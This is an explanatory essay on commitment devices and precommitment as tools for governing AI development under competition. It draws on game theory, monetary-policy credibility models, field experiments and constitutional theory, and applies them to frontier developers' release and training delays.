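# Commitment devices for long-term AI governance under competitive pressure

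## What a commitment device is and which problems it can solve

The most familiar example of a commitment device is Ulysses at the mast. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, but he knows that hearing it will make him want to steer towards them. So he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He orders them to hold their course whatever he does, and to attack him if he breaks free. When the song reaches him he struggles to get loose, but the ropes hold and the ship sails past.

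A commitment device is an arrangement that a person or organisation sets up now to remove an option they expect to find tempting later, or to add a penalty for choosing it. Binding one's own later choices in this way is called precommitment. Companies that build advanced AI face a version of Ulysses' difficulty. They announce that they will hold a model back until it is safe enough, but they have to keep their word months or years later, when holding back loses them customers.

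Economists use a slightly wider definition. *Commitment Contracts*, by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, defines a commitment device as any arrangement that people enter into to make it easier to fulfil their own future plans. Their *Commitment Devices* (2010) separates hard commitments from soft ones, where the only penalty for breaking a soft commitment is psychological. A smoker makes a hard commitment by giving a friend $500 to keep if she smokes again, and a soft one by only telling her family that she has quit.

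The person bound by a commitment device must also have chosen it. In *Time Preferences (Applications) II*, a lecture at MIT, Schilbach asked his students whether the course's quizzes were a commitment device. The quizzes push students to keep up with the reading, but by this definition they don't qualify, because the students had no choice about taking them. Similarly, a law that a government passes over a company's objections constrains the company but is not its commitment device. A law that the company asks for, partly to bind its own future managers, is closer to one.

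### Plans, promises, threats and contracts

Suppose a developer plans to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready. Safeguards are the security, monitoring and usage restrictions that keep a model's risks acceptable. The plan alone does not change what the developer would earn by releasing the model early.

If a developer breaks a promise not to release early, people who heard the promise may think worse of the developer. A promise therefore works as a soft commitment device, and its strength depends on whether anyone notices the breach and cares.

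A threat is meant to influence someone else's behavior, as in "if you release early, so will we". Carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it, so a threat often needs a commitment device before others will believe it.

Ordinary contracts are the hardest of these to tell apart from commitment devices, because a contract does carry penalties. But a contract is usually meant to exchange one party's performance for another's, and the parties can release each other whenever both want to. For example, a developer might agree with a large customer not to ship a model before testing ends. If both later want to ship early, the contract will not stop them. It works as a commitment device only if the other party does not want to release the developer from it.

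### Why developers feel pressure to release early

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The most obvious pressure on them comes from one another. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September 2026. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

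New models also lose commercial value quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept no similar limits.

Investors add to the competitive pressure. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for rented chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak, and owes the money however its business performs. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who objected that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could advance faster than safety. It is less clear that shareholders punish delay. When Anthropic announced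 on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares closed 15.9 percent higher, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But the index firm MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, reasonably declines to say how much of the rise came from the announcement.

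Governments often put more pressure on AI companies over terms of use than over release dates. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August and that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. National rivalry puts more direct pressure on speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues against stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

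### Two problems

Some of these pressures would exist even if a developer had no competitors. Suppose a company without rivals decides in January to test a model until June. By April the testing has become tedious, a payment to a supplier is due and customers are waiting. The managers who made the plan now want to abandon it, although they have learned nothing new about the risk. Economists call it time inconsistency when a plan that was best for a decision-maker at the time of adoption is no longer best for the same decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out. Ulysses had this kind of problem, since no rival stood to gain if he sailed past the Sirens.

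The other problem is that rivals may gain when one party holds back. A developer with no weakness of will, which wants the same thing in April as it did in January, may still do badly by waiting, because a competitor takes its customers in the meantime and the public ends up using a model with poor safeguards anyway.

*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes both problems when it says the leading companies "don't trust themselves, or each other". The two are easy to confuse because a rival's product launch is often what tempts managers to drop their plan. Inc. Russia, citing an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources, reported that some researchers fear commercial interests and competition could sway release decisions, and that a company that delays a release risks losing customers and a technical lead. A rough way to tell the problems apart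 is to ask whether the developer would still break its plan if nobody else could profit from its waiting. If so, a device that binds only that developer may be enough. Otherwise, whether a device works also depends on how the rival responds.

### A two-developer example

Two developers, X and Y, each choose whether to wait for safeguards or rush, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell in the tables below gives X's payoff, then Y's. Higher numbers are better.

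**Game A**

| | Y waits | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If X waits, Y gets 3 by waiting and 4 by rushing. If X rushes, Y gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing. Y does better by rushing in both cases, and the same is true for X. So both rush and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

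Now suppose X makes a binding unilateral pledge to wait, whatever Y does. Y would get 3 by waiting and 4 by rushing, so it rushes. The device works, in that X keeps its word, but X gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had without the pledge.

**Game B**

| | Y waits | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **X rushes** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Rushing alone now yields 2.5 instead of 4, and the values of the other outcomes stay the same. If X binds itself to wait, Y gets 3 by waiting and 2.5 by rushing, so Y waits too and both get 3.

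The developers in Game B may need a pledge even though both prefer the outcome in which both wait, because each is afraid of waiting alone, which has a payoff of only 1. Let *p* be the probability Y assigns to X waiting. Y's expected payoff is then 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from waiting and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, from rushing. Waiting is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If each developer thinks the other has a one-half chance of waiting, both will rush, even if neither is greedy or impatient.

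A binding pledge raises *p* to 1. An announcement alone may not change *p* at all, because if X secretly planned to rush, it would still want Y to wait (X would get 2.5 instead of 2) and so would make the same announcement. The pledge has to be credible, meaning Y has reason to expect X to keep it even when doing so puts X at a disadvantage.

The confidence that Y needs rises with the reward for rushing alone. It is two thirds when the reward is 2.5 and about 91 percent when the reward is 2.9. Once the reward passes 3, as in Game A, no level of confidence is enough. A device that also changes Y's incentives would help there. If an outside body fined each developer 1.5 points for rushing, rushing alone would yield 2.5 and rushing together 0.5, so waiting would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. A pledge by X that lapses if Y rushes might also help.

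### Which game are developers in?

Two-by-two tables omit much, including developers' ability to watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can continuously adjust their speed of development, from a full pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, both racing and pacing (deliberately limiting speed so that safeguards can keep up) are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not.

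The match with the tables is loose, but low risk resembles Game A and the middle range resembles Game B. This suggests that whether a pledge works could depend on how dangerous the firms believe the technology is and how much of the harm would fall on them. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

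People may rush for reasons other than their tolerance for risk. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The study combines the experiment with a model of it and concludes that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can all produce unsafe choices. The same fear drives the rushing in Game B. However, the participants were volunteers in a laboratory game, not AI companies, and each faced only their own risk, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both firms.

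How much a rival gains by pressing on alone may differ from one rival to another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and proven methods. A follower that relies on the leader this way slows down somewhat when the leader does, so it gains less from pressing on alone than it seems to. The argument is weaker for competition between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (quoted in StanislavKrym's 2026 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

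Anthropic's own view looks closer to Game A. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will not limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's unilateral six-week delay doesn't fit that interpretation well, though six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with an open-ended pledge.

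### How giving up options can help

In Game B, X improves its position by giving up a choice. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he came to this idea as a graduate student. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

A car sale shows how a commitment device works. The owner will accept $8,000 or more, and a buyer values the car at $10,000. Any price in between benefits both, so each can hold out for a better one. Before they meet, the buyer signs an enforceable agreement to give $3,000 to a third party if she pays more than $8,100. At $9,000, she would gain $1,000 on the car but lose $3,000 on the agreement. A seller who knows this can take $8,100 or keep the car, so the buyer gets a better price by making her own options worse.

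The agreement helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in a passage reproduced by Schweitzer Online, credited Schelling with showing that a party can gain by "overtly worsening its own options". The buyer also has to commit before the seller does. If the seller had already bound himself to refuse anything under $9,500, there would be no sale, although both wanted one.

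Schelling's point does not mean that self-binding always helps against a rival. The buyer's agreement works because it changes the seller's best response. In Game A, Y does best to rush whether or not X waits, so X's pledge to wait does not change Y's best response.

### Five questions to ask of any device

1. What sets it off?
2. Who judges whether that has happened?
3. What does a breach cost, and who pays?
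4. Who can amend or cancel it?
5. What happens if rivals are not bound?

Ulysses' arrangement answers the first four questions well. It takes effect when the ship approaches the Sirens, and the crew, who can see where the ship is, judge when that happens. If Ulysses breaches it, he faces their swords. The wax in their ears blocks any new orders as well as the song, so he cannot amend the arrangement while the Sirens are singing. The fifth question does not arise for him.

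Anthropic's delay of its next training run does much worse. The company itself decided to require a higher standard of security and of alignment (how far a model behaves as its makers intend), and it also judges when it has met that standard. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the legal risk of making a false statement there is some reason to believe the delay is real. But that risk comes from misreporting, and Anthropic would not obviously face it for ending the delay early. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, but nothing outside the company prevents it from deciding otherwise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers remain free to train during the delay.

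## Why good plans are abandoned: the economics of precommitment

A company can sincerely announce a delay like Anthropic's and later abandon it. Economists have described two ways this can happen. The company's priorities may shift as the date approaches, or they may stay the same but dropping the plan may become profitable once other people have acted on it.

### Priorities that shift with the calendar

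The idea of shifting priorities goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period. The consumer gives each future date a weight that depends on how far away it is, then picks the plan that looks best today. Strotz found that a consumer who is free to reconsider will generally abandon the plan, even if nothing unexpected has happened, because a date gains weight as it gets closer.

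Suppose a manager counts a benefit at full value if it comes this month and at half value if it comes later. Releasing a model in June would bring a benefit of 10, and releasing it in July with finished safeguards would bring 15. In January these are worth 5 and 7.5 to her, so she plans for July. In June the early release is worth 10 and the later one still only 7.5, so she releases early. If she had discounted benefits by 10 percent for each month of waiting, July would have looked better in June as well (13.5 against 10). More generally, Strotz proved that when the weight people give a benefit depends on how far away in time it is, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that they keep to their plans.

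Someone who foresees the problem can precommit. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and his own choice to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. The manager could admit in January that she will release in June, and get the most important safeguards done by then. A developer that doubts its own resolve may do better with a modest plan of this kind than with an ambitious plan and no commitment device.

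Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. His explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they make sacrifices to keep options open as well as to close them.

### Plans that fail because others anticipate the ending

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a patient decision-maker with stable goals may abandon a plan. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect any built there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

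Their other short example is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be more efficient, but a government that did so would get fewer inventions afterwards. In both cases, each decision is the best one available when the government makes it. But people form expectations about later decisions, and the later decision-maker has no reason to consider how those expectations affected earlier behavior. Kydland and Prescott say the case for rules is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

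Something similar could happen inside an AI developer. Suppose the company announces that it will hold a model back if safeguards are late, but its product teams expect it to release on schedule anyway, so they put their effort into the product rather than the safeguards. When the date comes, the safeguards are late, the company has already spent the money, and customers are waiting. Releasing may then be the better remaining choice, even though the company would not have faced that choice if its teams had believed the threat.

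### The inflation model

The standard model of this problem, from Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), is about inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages, and savers buy government bonds, based on the inflation they expect. The government then chooses actual inflation. If it chooses more than people expected, employment rises for a while and the government's debts shrink in real terms. Barro and Gordon calculated that in 1981, with about $1 trillion of American public debt outstanding, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

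The government wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number *a* measures how much harm inflation does, and because π is squared, the harm grows faster as inflation rises. The number *b* measures the benefit of each point of surprise inflation. A negative loss means the benefit exceeds the harm.

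Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The government chooses inflation after expectations have formed, so it takes πᵉ as given. One more point of inflation adds *a*π to the harm and *b* to the benefit, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a* = 2. People anticipate this and expect inflation of 2. Because inflation doesn't surprise them, the benefit disappears and the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. This is the outcome under discretion, which *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) defines as policy without guarantees about the government's future behavior.

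If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be 0. But the government could then set inflation at 2 and reduce its loss to ½ × 2² − 2 × 2 = −2. In the fourth case, the government keeps inflation at zero although people expect 2, and its loss is 4 because inflation below expectations reduces employment.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
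|---|---|---|---|
| Government breaks a rule people believe | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Government keeps a rule people believe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Government keeps a rule nobody believes | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A sincere government that nobody believes does worse than one that makes no promise, and being only partly believed also hurts. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) treats credibility as a matter of degree and assumes the public knows the probability that the policymaker will abandon its plan. If that probability is one quarter in the example above, people expect inflation of 0.5, and a government that keeps its word still has a loss of 1.

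The government in Barro and Gordon's model wants only what its citizens want, so replacing it with a more public-spirited one would not help. The problem does not depend on their simple equation either. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues built the same problem into a modern model of an economy in which firms change prices only slowly, and found that welfare was much lower than under inflation targeting.

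### When reputation is enough

Governments choose inflation repeatedly, so a government that breaks a zero-inflation rule today can lose people's trust tomorrow. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of avoiding one unit of loss next period. Suppose people believe the rule until the government breaks it, and never believe it again.

A breach immediately lowers the government's loss from 0 to −2, but raises it from 0 to 2 in every later period. Discounted to today, the later losses total 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). The government keeps the rule if this total is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least 0.5.

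The result depends heavily on how long people stay suspicious. Barro and Gordon mostly assume that distrust lasts one period. A government that breaks the rule then gains 2 now and loses 2δ next period, and since δ is below 1, it always gains by cheating. With two periods of distrust, the rule survives if δ is at least about 0.62, and with three, if it is at least about 0.54. Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to say which length will prevail. Permanent distrust deters best in the simple model, and they compare it to capital punishment. But if people sometimes mistake bad luck for a breach, they will also punish governments that kept their word, and a shorter punishment is likely to be better.

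A less ambitious rule can be credible when a promise of zero inflation is not. With one period of distrust and δ = 0.5, the government can credibly promise inflation of about 0.67. It gains less by breaking this promise because 0.67 is closer than zero to 2, the rate under discretion. The loss is about 0.22 per period, much closer to the loss under the ideal rule than under discretion.

A decision-maker who may soon leave office can fall below the threshold of 0.5, even though few people value next year at less than half of this year. Suppose a minister would normally use a discount factor of 0.9, has a 50 percent chance of leaving office before the next period, and doesn't care what happens after she leaves. Her effective discount factor is 0.45, so she breaks the rule.

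A known final period is worse because the government then has no future trust to protect. It will choose inflation of 2 in that period, and people will expect it to. Good behavior in the period before cannot change this, so the government has no reason to behave then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Doubt about the government's motives can weaken this result. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* explains that in some models a central bank resists inflation so that people will continue to think it might care only about inflation.

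Reputation can also fail when the temptation is unusually large. Suppose *b* is 4 in one period and 2 in every other. A breach in that period is worth 8, and even permanent distrust deters it only if δ is at least 0.8. A good record under ordinary temptation is therefore weak evidence of what a decision-maker will do when the temptation is much larger.

### Delegation and its price

A government that can't trust itself with the decision can give it to someone else. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who acts as if *a* were 4 sets inflation at 0.5 instead of 2. People expect this, and society's loss falls from 2 to 0.125. The legislature may later complain that the banker is too strict, as Rogoff notes, but it will reappoint the banker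 because it wants people to expect low inflation next time.

In the model so far, the best banker is one who cares only about inflation, but this choice has a drawback when circumstances change. Barro and Gordon also consider a version in which *b* varies, for example because a war makes revenue more valuable. Suppose *b* is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and whoever sets inflation learns its value only after people have formed their expectations. The table shows society's average loss, still calculated with society's own *a* of 1.

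| Who or what sets inflation | Inflation if *b* = 1 | Inflation if *b* = 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banker who acts as if *a* = 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Ideal flexible rule | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The banker in the third row is the best one available here. A stricter banker would respond too little when *b* is 3, and a milder one would bring back too much of the inflation that people expect. Rogoff's model is about employment and supply shocks (such as a sudden rise in oil prices), but he also concludes that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite, weight on inflation".

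Commitment devices trade flexibility for credibility. The more tightly a device restricts later choices, the more other people can rely on it, but the less room it leaves for responding to unforeseen events.

In principle, the ideal flexible rule avoids the trade-off. It requires falling prices when the temptation is small, which looks pointless at the time but keeps expected inflation at zero and allows a surprise when it is most valuable. However, it is hard to get anyone to follow the rule. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a suitable inflation target can get a central bank to follow it without distorting the bank's response to shocks, as long as unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. In the example, the government would appoint a banker who shares society's *a* but tell them to aim for inflation of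 −2. The banker would then choose −1 or 1, as in the last row.

*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* argues that flexibility and commitment need not conflict, because a bank's average inflation rate does not depend on how strongly it responds to recessions. That seems logically right, but a flexible rule only helps if outsiders can tell a justified response from an excuse. Rogoff doubts that lawmakers can list every contingency in advance. If they write a vague exception, the government may abuse it, and if they write a very detailed one, perhaps only the government will find it worthwhile to understand the details.

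*Two Fallacies* also raises an objection to delegation itself. If the government can overrule the bank, the two together still have the original problem. Rogoff takes this seriously, but replies that overruling a bank takes time, since legislatures hold hearings and debates, and the people who would lose from inflation can stall. Even a short delay can be useful if surprise inflation has only short-term effects. This defense is weaker when the legislature is unanimous, because then nobody wants to stall.

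### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a party break a commitment in stated circumstances, usually with some penalty. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled one for central banks. The government appoints a strict central banker but keeps the right to override the banker by accepting a fixed penalty, which might be political embarrassment or a difficult vote.

Suppose, in the example, that the bank normally keeps inflation at zero and *b* is normally 2, but in an emergency *b* rises to 10. Overriding the bank would gain the government 2 in an ordinary year and 50 in an emergency. If an override also imposes a loss of 10 on the government, it leaves the bank alone in ordinary years but would override it in an emergency. The bank anticipates this and, in an emergency, raises inflation to about 5.5 itself, which is just enough to reduce the government's gain from an override to 10.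 In Lohmann's model, too, the bank gives way when shocks are extreme, so the government gets its flexibility without using the override clause.

This design does not require anyone to define an emergency in advance. The government can call anything an emergency, but it incurs a penalty each time, so it has a reason to do so only when much is at stake. The penalty has to be roughly the right size, because one below 2 would deter nothing and one above 50 would have the same effect as having no clause. The clause also reduces credibility somewhat. If emergencies come one year in twenty, people will expect inflation of about 0.28 every year, and keeping it at zero in an ordinary year will cause a loss of about 0.55 instead of none. The escape language in Anthropic's safety policy can be judged the same way, by whether the company loses anything from using it.

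### Central bank independence in practice

Many countries have made their central banks more independent of the government. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 developed countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had clearly lower average inflation, and independence had no measurable effect on real economic performance. Some economists concluded that independence lowered inflation without harming the economy.

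The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation would also appear if something else caused both. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation get both. A public that dislikes inflation could have the same effect. Comparing countries can't easily settle this, because the laws that define independence rarely change within a country, and informal pressure can change while the law stays the same. In Alex Cukierman's regressions, published in 1992, the link between legal independence and low inflation disappeared when he included less developed countries.

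Binder (2018) studied political pressure directly, using written reports on individual central banks. She found that about 10 percent of banks were under pressure on average, and that pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Her measure is closer than a legal index to what the theory describes. The association doesn't prove that pressure causes inflation, because governments may pressure their central banks when the economy is already in trouble.

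Central bank independence also seems to have drawbacks. In *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, Hansen compared crises in up to 142 countries between 1970 and 2012. Banking crises led to larger rises in unemployment and larger falls in credit and share prices where central banks were more independent. The damage was smaller where the central bank's mandate included employment or did not rank inflation above its other goals, and these banks did not produce the extra inflation that the early theory had predicted. Hansen attributes the greater damage to independent banks focusing too narrowly on inflation to respond well to a banking crisis. If so, this is the drawback of delegation that Rogoff identified, occurring in a kind of emergency that his model did not include.

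Central bank independence probably helps to keep inflation low, but researchers can't say with confidence how much of the difference in inflation between countries it explains. A law granting independence may work partly because the country already had people willing to defend it.

### Experiments with people who bind themselves

Field experiments on individuals allow firmer conclusions, because researchers can randomly choose who is offered a commitment device. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of these, 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who turned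 it down, than in the control group.

The survey had also asked people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, first in the near future and then in the more distant future. Women who were less patient about the near future than about the distant future were more likely to open the account. Strotz's theory predicts this for people who know their preferences are inconsistent over time.

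Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a harsher contract. Smokers deposited money in an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer helped only the people who accepted it, roughly one extra person quit for every four contracts, so the device seems to have worked quite well for the few who took it.

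People who accept a commitment can also choose a bad one. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people in the Philippines a contract to save in regular instalments, with a penalty for default that they set themselves. Offering this contract raised bank savings four times as much as offering an account that only restricted withdrawals, but 55 percent of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. The explanation that best fits John's data is that they chose penalties too small to overcome their temptation. People who seemed fully aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they could see the contract was too weak for them.

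### What carries over to a company

Strotz allowed for the decision-maker to be a firm, but a firm has no single set of priorities that changes over time. A comparison near the end of his paper fits companies better. He describes a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the yearly income of an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over, with his own favorites. The family's plans are unstable even if every brother is consistent. Similarly, an executive who approves a long testing period may leave before it ends, or may come to answer to different investors. A commitment device therefore has to bind people who never agreed to it, and governments face the same difficulty with their successors.

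The experiments apply less directly to companies. A smoker who fails the test loses her own money, while a fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, who may not have made the decision. Companies can also pay lawyers to find a way out. But John's finding about weak penalties seems highly relevant, since a developer that writes its own safety commitments also sets its own penalties. It has an additional reason to keep them small because it wants credit for the commitment without much risk of incurring a penalty.

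Reputation probably works less well for an AI developer than for a central bank. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures regularly, so the public soon notices a breach, whereas a developer can weaken its safeguards without anyone outside knowing. Punishment is also less reliable. People who expect higher inflation ask for higher wages to protect themselves, and this punishes the government, but customers can punish a developer only by giving up a product they would otherwise buy. If losing trust reduced the developer's payoff by only 0.5 per period instead of 2, while a breach still gained it 2, its discount factor would have to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.5 for reputation to deter a breach.

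The horizon may be short too. Because new models lose their commercial value quickly, one well-timed early release could bring in a large part of what a model will ever earn. A developer that expects a lasting lead from reaching some capability first faces something like the single period in which *b* doubles. However, a listed company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect in later years, so an executive who owns shares may lose money as soon as the company loses trust, even if he plans to leave soon. This only helps if investors notice the breach and think that trust is worth money.

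A company could likewise delegate release decisions to a board that cares more about safety than its shareholders do. Rogoff's results suggest that such a board should not care about safety alone, and that it will add little if people who want to release early can quickly replace it.

The largest difference between central banks and AI developers is competition. A central bank that wins complete trust gets the benefit of low inflation, whatever other central banks do. A developer in Game A that won the same trust would still face a rival that does better by rushing.

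## Whether governments can bind their successors

A legislature that passes a law restraining AI developers can later repeal it, just as it can repeal a law that makes a central bank independent. In Britain, Parliament can repeal any Act by a simple majority. Constitutional lawyers usually explain that if one Parliament could bind the next, the next would no longer be sovereign. Many countries put some rules in a constitution that is harder to change, but a large enough majority can usually change those too. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933.

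### Constitutions as self-binding

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made an early case for seeing constitutions as commitment devices in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A nation predictably makes some bad decisions, for example in a panic or just before an election.
2. In calmer moments its people can foresee this.
3. They can then write a constitution that makes those decisions harder.

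In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely withdrew his earlier argument. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this was too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He noted that Ulysses had constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

The weak point is the word "they" in the third premise, because the people who write a constitution are often not the people it restrains. Many of the framers of the American constitution disliked state laws that let debtors pay in paper money, so they prohibited the states from issuing it. This prohibition restrained debtors and state legislators more than the framers themselves.

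The third premise also assumes that somebody can enforce the constitution. Ulysses's crew could keep him tied to the mast, but nobody outside a nation can hold it to its constitution. *Ulysses Rebound*, a York University thesis, calls these objections the binding-others problem and the non-bindingness problem. It replies that people often don't control whether they are committed. That may be true of commitment in a broad sense, but a commitment device requires the consent of the people it binds, and later generations did not consent.

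An older example supports Seip. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who admired the Persians because even their kings could not repeal an established law. In the Book of Daniel, Spinoza's source, officials want to get rid of Daniel, so they persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable decree that they know Daniel will break, against praying to anyone but the king. Darius spends the day looking for a way to save Daniel, then has him thrown to the lions. The officials used the king's inability to repeal the decree against Daniel, and a large AI company that asks for a strict and permanent licensing law could be doing something similar to its smaller rivals.

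### Rules that make majority rule possible

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, argues that a nation founded on the consent of the governed has reason to accept rules that were written two centuries ago and made deliberately hard to change, because they give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Just as nobody can play chess without rules about how the pieces move, voters cannot decide anything together without rules about who votes, when they vote and how to count the votes. If every majority could rewrite those rules, the first party to win an election might change them to stay in power permanently.

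Holmes's argument is convincing for rules about procedure, though it only shows that a democracy needs some fixed rules, and the ones it inherited may not be the best. The argument is much weaker for laws that settle a policy, because voters can govern themselves without a limit on carbon emissions or on the size of AI training runs. Someone could extend it by saying that a law against irreversible harm also protects later generations' ability to choose. But people would first have to agree on which harms are irreversible and how likely they are, and they often want different laws because they disagree about this.

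### Disagreement is not drunkenness

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, raises another objection to the comparison with Ulysses. In his first example, a driver gives her car keys to a friend before a party and tells him not to return them if she is drunk. When he refuses her at midnight, he is respecting the decision she made while sober, knowing that alcohol would impair her judgment. Waldron contrasts her with Bridget, who is torn between religious views. One day Bridget decides firmly for faith in a personal God, gives a friend the keys to her theological library and tells him never to return them. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the keys. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in Bridget's argument with herself.

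Waldron's argument has three premises. Holding people to an earlier decision respects their judgment only if that judgment has since been impaired. In politics, people who want to change an inherited rule have usually thought about it and disagree in good faith. A court that enforces the rule against them, unlike a rope that physically restrains someone, has to make its own judgment about a disputed question. He concludes that constitutional limits on majorities need a justification other than self-binding.

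In *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) raises the question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer this is easy, because the sorceress Circe has warned Ulysses what the Sirens' song does, but voters rarely have a warning that everyone accepts.

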